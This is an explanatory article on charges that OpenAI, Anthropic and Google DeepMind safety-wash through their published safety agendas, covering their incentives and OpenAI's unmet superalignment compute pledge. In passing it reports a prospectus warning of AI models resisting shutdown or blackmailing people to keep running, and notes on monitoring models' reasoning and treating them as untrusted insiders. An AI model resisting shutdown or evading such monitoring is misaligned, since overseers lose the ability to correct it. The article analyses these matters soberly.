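# Safety-washing charges against AI developers' published safety agendas

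## What is a developer's safety agenda, and what does the charge of safety-washing say?

Safety-washing means presenting work, or a whole organisation, as making artificial intelligence (AI) safer when it has little or no such effect. The word is modelled on greenwashing, in which companies present themselves as better for the environment than they are. Critics mainly accuse frontier developers of it. These are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

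All three companies have warned that their technology could do severe harm and have published plans for research meant to prevent it. Critics charge that these plans do more to improve a company's reputation, recruiting and influence over regulation than to guide its research. Anthropic and OpenAI reply that they have to work on the most advanced systems to help make them safe.

### The main agendas

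A safety agenda is a developer's published statement of which safety research problems it will work on and how. Most of the problems fall under alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question. It describes an optimistic scenario in which existing techniques are nearly enough, an intermediate one that requires a large scientific effort, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can solve the problem and the company's job is to warn others. The company spread its research over six directions, including mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internal workings), but did not say how much staff or money each would get.

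OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published in July, was more specific. It announced a team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it at great scale. OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute (computing power) it had secured to date, but never came near to meeting that pledge, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

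In April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It sorts the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into misuse by people, misalignment of the AI itself, honest mistakes, and structural risks that arise between many people, organisations and systems. The paper addresses only misuse and misalignment. Against misalignment, it proposes training the model under better oversight and, in case that fails, monitoring and restricting it as a company would an untrusted insider.

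In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI repeated its aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It admitted that it did not know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and committed to slowing or stopping work that it could not safeguard. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay under his own name, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He judged that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. He also conceded that the main method OpenAI was counting on to check its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they act, was becoming less reliable. Because he wrote partly as "I" and partly on behalf of OpenAI, the unsigned statement is a better basis for holding the company to its commitments.

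### Agendas, frameworks and system cards

Developers publish two other kinds of safety document, and an outsider can hold a company to each in a different way.

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches given levels of capability. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared several of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they share tests during training, before release and after release, as well as conditions for halting development or release if the safeguards fall short. Laws have begun to apply to these documents, and OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices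 line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a particular model. In it, the developer describes the tests it ran, the model's results, and the safeguards it put in place. These are claims about the past, and somebody with access to the model can repeat at least some of the tests. A framework is a conditional promise, which the company breaks if a model reaches the stated level and the stated safeguard is missing.

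An agenda is much harder to break. Researchers change direction for good reasons, and the companies reserve the right to do so. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had "little attachment" to its plans, OpenAI expected its superalignment priorities to "evolve substantially", and Shah and colleagues called their approach exploratory. Any honest research group would write something similar. But these caveats also let a company drop nearly everything in an agenda without breaking a promise. That is one reason why critics distrust agendas and why the few hard numbers in them, such as OpenAI's 20 per cent and its four-year deadline, attract so much attention.

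Plans in a safety agenda can later become commitments. In its 2023 agenda, Anthropic announced that it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, an early form of a safety framework. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as something to build towards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced, which turned a goal into a rule that outsiders can, in principle, catch the company breaking.

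### Where the word comes from

Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to describe the cards in hotel bathrooms that ask guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. He concluded that the hotels' real aim was often to save money on laundry.

The post that proposed the AI version of the word, Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), also mentions the hotel cards. It appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about alignment took place. Scholl's main example was a two-acre butterfly reserve that the oil company Chevron maintains cheaply and spends many millions advertising, though he could trace the spending claim only to one book hostile to the company. His AI example was a new firm that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the firm argued that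 the work would gather feedback about what people want. He thought the project would probably do harm, but said he had spoken to nobody there. He also acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people behind the hotel cards earnestly care.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. A commenter remembered hearing it often in 2018 among people who worked on AI ethics, mostly on Twitter. Scholl had searched for it before he posted and found little.

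Six months later, *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) brought the word to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Vaintrob had drafted her post before she noticed Scholl's, which she acknowledged, and she described the methods more concretely. A company might choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or use "safety" for other things the public wants from AI, such as freedom from bias. It might also set up a safety team and show it off to the press but give it little power. Vaintrob worried that people would take jobs at harmful companies in good faith, that everyone would feel safer than they are, and that a firm already credited with safety work would lose its reason to do it.

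Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the word in a narrower sense in their academic paper *Safetywashing*, where they asked whether AI safety benchmarks, the field's standard tests, measure progress in safety at all.

### Three versions of the charge

People who accuse a developer of safety-washing may mean that it is insincere, that its agenda is positioning, or that it mislabels its work. These accusations are independent, and evidence for one may not support the others.

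The gravest charge is insincerity, meaning that a company's leaders publish a plan they do not intend to follow. A critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, leans this way. It claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models and would not push the frontier. It claims that Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models, which the company described as advancing the frontier, without clearly admitting a change of policy. The critique also holds Anthropic to its 2023 agenda, in which the company wrote that it should always act as though the pessimistic scenario might be true until it had good evidence otherwise. But Anthropic also wrote there that safety research needs frontier models and that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers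 far behind, and it did not promise to stay second-best. If its leaders made such a promise, they made it privately, so the case depends on the testimony of the people they told.

To prove that a safety agenda was insincere, a critic has to show what the company's leaders believed when they published it. A later change of course does not show this, because people change their minds. Internal messages or budgets from the time would, and so would a specific pledge that the company never set aside resources for. Outsiders can also look at how the company drops a plan, though this is weaker evidence. A company that announces the change and gives reasons looks more sincere than one that leaves the old page up.

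An agenda brings a company recruits, goodwill and a voice in regulation. The charge of positioning is that these benefits shape the agenda's content, whatever its writers intend. Matuschak found *Core views* unpersuasive for a similar reason in his published note, *Anthropic*. He saw no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders, employees or the organisation itself, all of which he thought pushed hard towards acceleration, and he wanted an extended justification for any claim that Anthropic would resist them. He is largely right about the text. Anthropic acknowledged that companies might race one another and that its own forecasts might be "biased by our work on AI development", but it did not explain how it would resist these incentives.

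A subtler form of the complaint is about which problems developers choose to work on. Anthropic holds that serious safety work requires building large models, and Shah and colleagues preferred measures that fit easily into current training methods. These conclusions are convenient for companies whose business is building large models by current methods, but they may also be correct. Anthropic argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques do not work on small models at all. Shah and colleagues left structural risks aside because, they said, a single developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions, but they did call for shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom.

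Showing that a company benefits from its safety agenda proves little. OpenAI ended its superalignment announcement by urging machine-learning experts to switch fields and apply, and a sincere team would have done the same. A critic needs to compare the company's research with what it would have done without the agenda, and to check whether it neglects problems whose solutions would reduce its sales while rivals with other incentives, or academics with no commercial ones, work on them. It also matters whether the agenda has ever delayed a product.

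The mislabelling charge is about the work itself. Critics argue that what a company calls safety research is really capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more able, or work the company would have done anyway to have something to sell. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made chatbots politer and also turned them into a product. Anthropic responded directly to the objection in 2023, arguing that RLHF was safety research because later safety techniques built on it, it made models more useful as assistants in alignment work, and its commercial value might lead other developers to make their models safer. The last argument can be used to excuse almost anything that sells. The first is stronger, because outsiders can check whether the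 later techniques exist and work.

OpenAI's plans raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2023 its goal was an automated *alignment* researcher. In 2026 its goal was an automated *AI* researcher that would advance deep learning and alignment together. OpenAI commented that such a system can also be a safety researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that some people hope AI that improves AI will bring a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear this kind of AI. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment had usually been intertwined with general progress in AI.

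Showing that work is mislabelled as safety requires technical evidence about whether it reduces some danger by more than ordinary product development would. It also requires agreement on what counts as a danger. A reader of Vaintrob's post objected that anyone can measure a factory's carbon emissions, whereas nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" could become a "bludgeon" against people with a different view of it. A researcher who finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy, and works on bias or faulty medical software, can honestly call that work safety. Vaintrob agreed that she did not want more bludgeons, but doubted that the right approach to climate or animal welfare was much clearer.

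Dan Hendrycks, later a co-author of the 2024 benchmark paper, had suggested a partial remedy in the comments under Scholl's post. Researchers who claim that a paper lowers the risk of human extinction would fill in a questionnaire explaining how. Another commenter predicted that researchers would treat the forms as box-ticking, and feared that the forms would push more people to claim a safety benefit. One of Hendrycks's employees replied that written answers at least give critics something definite to criticize, which conversation and blog posts do not.

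### Does safety-washing require intent?

Participants in a forum argued over this question in the case of Anthropic's fellowship programme in safety research. One was willing to assume that about a sixth of the projects ended up outside safety and that another sixth served both safety and capabilities. They thought this was a good ratio, since research often ends somewhere other than where it began. Another called it a central example of safety-washing, but added that the researchers had probably not done it on purpose.

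The programme's defenders argued that safety-washing has to be deliberate. One said that "accidental safetywashing" made no more sense than accidental first-degree murder. Another asked why critics did not simply say "bad safety research". This defender argued that critics who said "safety-washing" were attacking the researchers' motives, which is a more complicated hypothesis than error and so needs more evidence. The same defender thought that if people inside knew the work was a sham, some of them would surely have resigned and said so, and had heard of no such case at Anthropic.

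Their main opponent answered that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheme either. With billions of dollars at stake, the opponent argued, outsiders should be as suspicious of a leading developer's safety research as they would be of "cigarette safety" work at a tobacco company, because the tobacco company's statisticians no doubt also thought they were honest. The opponent added that people's silence proved little, since Anthropic had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements, though it had since said it did not plan to enforce them. The defenders thought the tobacco comparison unfair because many of the supervisors had worried about AI risk for years before they joined. The opponent doubted that this was true of most fellows, or that it offered much protection.

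The exchange became much less heated once the opponent defined safety-washing as research so skewed by the company's economic and reputational incentives that its errors repeatedly favour the company, perhaps without anyone noticing. One defender was astonished that the word meant this. The same defender had already said that a claim of bias, with a small chance of deliberate deceit, would have met much less resistance.

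The charge of insincerity depends on intent, but the charges of positioning and mislabelling do not, so critics can avoid most of this dispute by saying which charge they mean. The two sides would still disagree about the burden of proof. The defenders have the stronger case when the accusation is deceit, because it concerns particular people's states of mind and error is usually the simpler explanation. Their opponent is right about skewed incentives, which are normal in research that a company pays for and are reason enough to ask for outside checks without an admission of deceit.

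## What could a company gain from publishing a safety agenda?

A published safety agenda might help a developer win customers, hire researchers, influence regulation and sell shares. Critics who accuse a developer of positioning tend to assume these benefits exist, but the evidence is fairly direct for recruiting and mostly guesswork for customers.

### Reputation

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered three incentives for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to research safe AI: reputation, regulation and usefulness. A reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers, and safety research makes it less likely that a serious accident will ruin that reputation. Some research helps a company obey the law, for example where regulators want it to explain an AI system's decisions. Other research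 improves the product, as RLHF did.

These incentives reward some kinds of safety research more than others. RLHF prevents embarrassing incidents now by stopping chatbots from insulting their users. Debate, a technique in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, was too undeveloped to help with current products, and Delaney and colleagues expected it to do less for a company's reputation. They also thought companies were unlikely to gain stronger incentives to study the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, or to build small examples of deceptive AI for testing safety techniques. If they are right, an agenda written to improve a company's reputation would favour problems that customers can already see.

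Delaney and colleagues reasoned about these incentives and did not measure what any company had gained. They cited surveys in which most people worried about AI risks and supported safety work, but people who say this may still choose a cheaper or more capable chatbot. They also deliberately left out the values of leaders and staff. They noted that the founders of all three companies had wanted to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but that it was unclear how this would affect the choice between research topics. They added that profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew. Their analysis therefore describes what a purely self-interested company would do, which critics can use as a baseline for judging what the companies did.

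It is hard to tell from sales figures whether customers pay for safety. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Much of the growth came from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and do office work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's IPO prospectus, the blogger thezvi thought that growth slowed in the third quarter partly because Anthropic's models were weaker than its rivals' at the time. Customers seem to care a lot about what the models can do. A reputation for safety might still decide a contract when two models are about equally good, but total revenue wouldn't show that.

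There is better evidence that companies fear a bad reputation. Anthropic told investors that its brand and results could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also said that an accident at another developer could damage the whole industry, including its own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company with this fear has a selfish reason to prevent accidents, especially ones the public would notice.

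De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how developers use safety publications to present themselves. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and selected 75 documents from the top results, finishing in July 2025. The sample consists of 38 news updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and 9 help or research pages, so it covers much more than safety agendas. They used critical discourse analysis, interpreting the wording of texts to see how it gives somebody power or legitimacy. Two researchers independently coded samples to agree on a scheme, and one then applied it to every document.

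De and colleagues found that the companies wrote at length about responsibility and divided it among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but were vague about who would answer for harm that had already happened. The companies also presented themselves as indispensable. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with the technology's effects on society. Google argued that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, worked best in the vast majority of cases. Anthropic wanted any rules to be as "surgical" as possible. De and colleagues concluded that this language made the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside control over them.

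The quotations support the description of how the companies talk, but the conclusion about control is harder to test because almost anything a company writes can be made to fit it. Google also wrote that some uses of AI could transform society so much that leaving the standards to companies would be undemocratic. De and colleagues read this concession as a way of strengthening Google's authority over ordinary cases. But Google would presumably have written the same sentence if it sincerely wanted democratic control over the most serious uses.

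De and colleagues were open about most of these limits. They acknowledged that they had read only public documents from three companies, that their interpretations would not generalise, and that finding out how audiences react would take surveys or experiments. Their study therefore cannot show whether the documents improved anyone's opinion of the companies or what the writers intended. They went too far in concluding that the companies' invitations to take part often mask merely symbolic engagement, because they did not find out what happened to the people who accepted.

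### Recruiting

The best evidence about recruiting comes from an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He said he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice swayed them, and that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi liked this mechanism but pointed out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. Rivals might then overestimate how much recruits care.

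Amodei has an interest in this story because it supports what he calls a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts responsible practices and competition pushes its rivals to copy them. But he is also admitting, as critics allege, that a reputation for safety brings Anthropic staff it would otherwise have to compete harder for, and he is in a good position to know. He gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether safety decides a tenth of Anthropic's hires or half of them.

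Job candidates can read a company's safety agenda before they accept an offer, but they usually cannot check how much compute its safety team gets. That gives a company an incentive to copy the parts of a rival's safety practice that candidates can see. Competition for recruits can create a "race to the top" on safety only if candidates, or the people who advise them, also find out about the parts they cannot see, such as compute.

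80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers that do good, listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety on its job board. A critic complained to its staff that some of these jobs were in IT support, product management or general software engineering. The critic feared that applicants would think they were making AI safer while helping the companies grow, and that the companies would use their alignment work to attract more idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, which looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had, and kept most of the others.

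A defender of taking such jobs replied that safety staff can see what happens inside a company, influence the colleagues who build its models and blow the whistle if necessary. This argument is reasonable for safety researchers but much weaker for IT support staff. The complaint illustrates how a company's reputation can help it fill jobs that have little to do with safety. But the label came from the job board, so the complaint is poor evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic misled anyone, and the critic could only guess how many applicants misunderstood what they were applying for.

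In April 2026 OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship on the same day that The New Yorker published a critical investigation of the company. OpenAI may have timed the announcement to soften bad publicity, or it may have planned it long before and the dates coincided. Only OpenAI's planning records could settle this, and the fellowship could pay for useful research either way.

### Regulation

A company that already publishes its safety practices can ask the government to require the same of everyone. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a Republican proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. He wanted a federal standard instead that would require developers of powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce national security and other risks. Anthropic already did this, he said, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, according to CNA's *Anthropic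 CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The standard would therefore have required little new from these three companies. The reason Amodei gave for a law was that companies might become less willing to disclose such information as their models grew more powerful.

Developers have also supported two California bills on outside verification and auditing of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. This support costs a company least if it already pays for outside tests. It also gives the company a say in who does the checking and what they look at.

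In his November 2026 essay Amodei asked for much more than disclosure. He proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report:

- Companies would assess risks before they release a model to the public, and also when they begin training it or using it internally. They would disclose serious incidents.
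- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to that of employees, would check a company's safety work from the inside.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
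- The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that did not meet the safety standards for its level of capability.

Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he wanted companies that obeyed the law to remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a statement. They proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which the industry would raise in steps as safety methods improved. Before each step a company would have to show that it had dealt with the risks. They did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) noted. A statement without a regulator or penalties can improve OpenAI's image while requiring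 almost nothing of the company. But Altman and Brockman also pointed to a real problem when they argued that the whole industry needs common rules because otherwise a careful company loses to careless ones.

Critics say that companies like Anthropic want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar objection to the November essay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argued that only the largest companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei said a lot about keeping AI under control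 without addressing how to control the officials who could switch it off.

Most start-ups would escape Amodei's rules because they do not build models near the frontier. The barrier would affect a company trying to join the leaders, which would have to pay for audits, security and resident evaluators before it had anything like Anthropic's income. Critics can also point to a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October 2026. One of the company's senior lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The leak is strong evidence that Anthropic wanted to write the rules, but weaker evidence of why.

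The waiting period doesn't fit the theory well. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it would fall behind its rivals unless it used AI to improve AI. Amodei asked Congress to slow down this same activity. The wait would most constrain the company with the best new model, since that company would gain the most from using it immediately. But a wait that applied to everyone would also benefit Anthropic by letting it be careful without falling behind.

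The economist Alex Tabarrok has questioned the capture charge on other grounds. He argued that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public, and much of the public distrusts the industry. This makes quiet capture less likely, though companies can still shape the technical details that few people follow. It is plausible that a law like the one Amodei proposed would create a barrier to competition, but nobody can yet measure the effect because Congress has not passed one.

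Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded by promoting a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A moderate proposal can help a company if it draws support away from a ban. Amodei said he rejected even a pause because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever changed its mind about the last point.

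Voluntary promises may also help companies avoid binding rules. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word safety agreement with the White House, and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that self-regulation had consistently failed and that the new agreement lacked the specific guidelines in the commitments companies made under President Biden. Google replied that it tests its models appropriately, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they were bringing in outside assessors. The promises may not be why the companies escaped binding rules. Trump had repealed Biden's order on AI on the first day of his second term, and he saw fast development as the way to beat China. Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as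 a complete solution.

### Investors

In September Amodei and Altman both called for slower AI development. Some critics told AP that the two men seemed to be courting investors before their companies sold shares, and preparing for midterm elections that might bring in politicians less friendly to AI. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it. That sum doesn't show how much its safety work contributed, since buyers were also considering its revenue, which had grown fourteenfold in a year.

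The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October is more useful evidence. Its founders called the company "deeply values-driven" and presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic also claimed to take a different approach from a typical company. The list of risks takes up 93 of the 335 pages and includes models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. The equivalent list from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, takes up 38 of more than 250 pages.

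The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists of risks are common in IPO filings. Companies also list risks because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a danger it knew about. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic had told shareholders a great deal about the risks to them but had told the public little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires a prospectus to disclose the risks to investors, so the warnings are equally weak evidence of candour and of marketing.

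The more telling evidence is what Anthropic played down. Many news reports treated its warnings as startling, but thezvi thought them muted for a company with Anthropic's views. He found that it mentioned the danger to human survival only briefly, treated alignment largely as an ordinary engineering problem and understated its willingness to pay real costs for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If investors were eager to pay for safety, Anthropic would have had good reason to tell them what it was prepared to give up. It seems to have expected them to worry about the cost. (A month later it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which was more than thezvi had expected it to do alone.)

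Anthropic also warned investors that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could hurt the business by bringing "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This had already begun to happen. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the Defense Department, a large customer, labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift its restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its technology.

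### Benefit and motive

A sincere company would gain from publishing its agenda too, and Anthropic counts on this. It argues that commercial success pays for safety research on the most advanced models and gives it influence over rivals and governments. By this argument, a safety agenda that attracts customers and staff is working as intended. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission, and acknowledged that it had made many mistakes.

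One objection to the argument applies even if everyone is sincere. According to thezvi, when Anthropic builds frontier models, it pushes its rivals to raise their standards and also to move faster. If even Anthropic's standards are too low, the combined effect is bad for everyone else. He added that a company can set a good example from second place, so wanting to influence rivals does not by itself explain wanting to lead.

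The claim that revenue pays for safety is easier to test than anyone's motives. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It has also made agreements worth up to $807 billion, some of them conditional, for chips, data centres and computing power over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally that The Indian Express cited. A shortage of money can no longer explain why any particular piece of safety research goes undone. If Anthropic's argument is right, spending on safety should have grown with the business.

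## Did OpenAI give its superalignment team the compute it promised?

The team almost certainly did not get a fifth of OpenAI's compute. Several people who worked on it or close to it have told reporters so, and Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, complained publicly as he left that it had been short of compute. When US senators asked about the pledge, OpenAI replied that it had promised the compute to safety work across the whole company, and did not claim that the team had received it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it kept that promise.

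### The wording

OpenAI made the pledge twice in its announcement of 5 July 2023. In the first paragraph, it said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, its word for AI much smarter than people.

Both sentences promised a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it might have later. Readers could easily miss that limit. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports a Twitter post in which Leike left it out, writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which is close to the original but brings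 out a second possible meaning, that the pledge covers capacity OpenAI had already booked for use up to 2027.

OpenAI also left it unclear who would get the compute. "This effort" in the first paragraph most naturally means the new team's work. In the later passage, OpenAI assigned the compute to the problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. The purpose was clearer, because OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation and bias. OpenAI could therefore have shared the compute among several teams and kept its word, provided they were working on superintelligence alignment.

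### How much compute was a fifth?

OpenAI did not say how much compute it had in July 2023. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, where one equals the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

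If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of the 2023 figure, about 20,600, and never added to it, that amount would have made up 5.3 per cent of the company's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.2 per cent at the end of 2025. OpenAI could therefore have met the literal terms of a "20 per cent" pledge while devoting little more than one per cent of its compute to it by the third year.

These figures are rough, especially the one for 2023. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its computing had drawn on 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the 2023 figure could be off by up to a quarter either way. That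 alone would put the pledged fifth anywhere between about 15,500 and 25,800 H100-equivalents. OpenAI presumably also had less compute in July than in December.

The true figure could be much higher because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had "secured". Epoch AI estimates the compute OpenAI was using, but OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, mostly on long contracts, and a company can sign a contract well before anyone installs the hardware. If by July 2023 OpenAI had already contracted for all the compute it was using at the end of 2024, a fifth would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times as much. OpenAI has not published how much compute it had under contract.

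OpenAI also did not publish a timetable. In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited a source who said the team never had clear metrics for working out its share. The source said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or something like 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The table applies these readings to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023. An H100-year is the work one H100 can do in a year.

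| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents in use | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent in each year | 20,600 throughout | 82,400 H100-years |
| 5 per cent in each year | 5,150 throughout | 20,600 H100-years |
| 2 per cent for three years, then 14 per cent | 2,060, rising to 14,420 | 20,600 H100-years |

Providing a steady 5 per cent and providing the compute late add up to the same total, but late compute is less useful to a research team, since compute that arrives in 2027 can't help with an experiment planned for 2023. Late compute is also far easier for OpenAI to provide, because the company's supply has grown quickly.

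### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never had anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's questions.

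A small budget in the first year would fit a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth. The refusals might fit it too, if OpenAI was short of chips and expected to have plenty later. But OpenAI could have told the team about such a plan, and the source who described the competing readings said the team never got an explanation. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the same source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

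Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and several other board members fired Sam Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever did not come back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source said the problems had been there from the beginning. The timing matters to the charge of insincerity because OpenAI may have meant its July pledge and abandoned it after the boardroom fight, whereas the pledge would look empty from the start if OpenAI never set the compute aside. The sources agreed that the team was far below 20 per cent throughout, but it had existed for only four months when Altman was fired, and OpenAI could have been slow to start.

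After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. He gave no figure and did not mention the pledge. His "past few months" fits the account of a shortage that worsened after November better than one of constant neglect, though he may have been describing only the worst of it. A report carried by OODA Loop that week quoted a person from the team who said OpenAI had often refused requests for a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the report may not be independent evidence.

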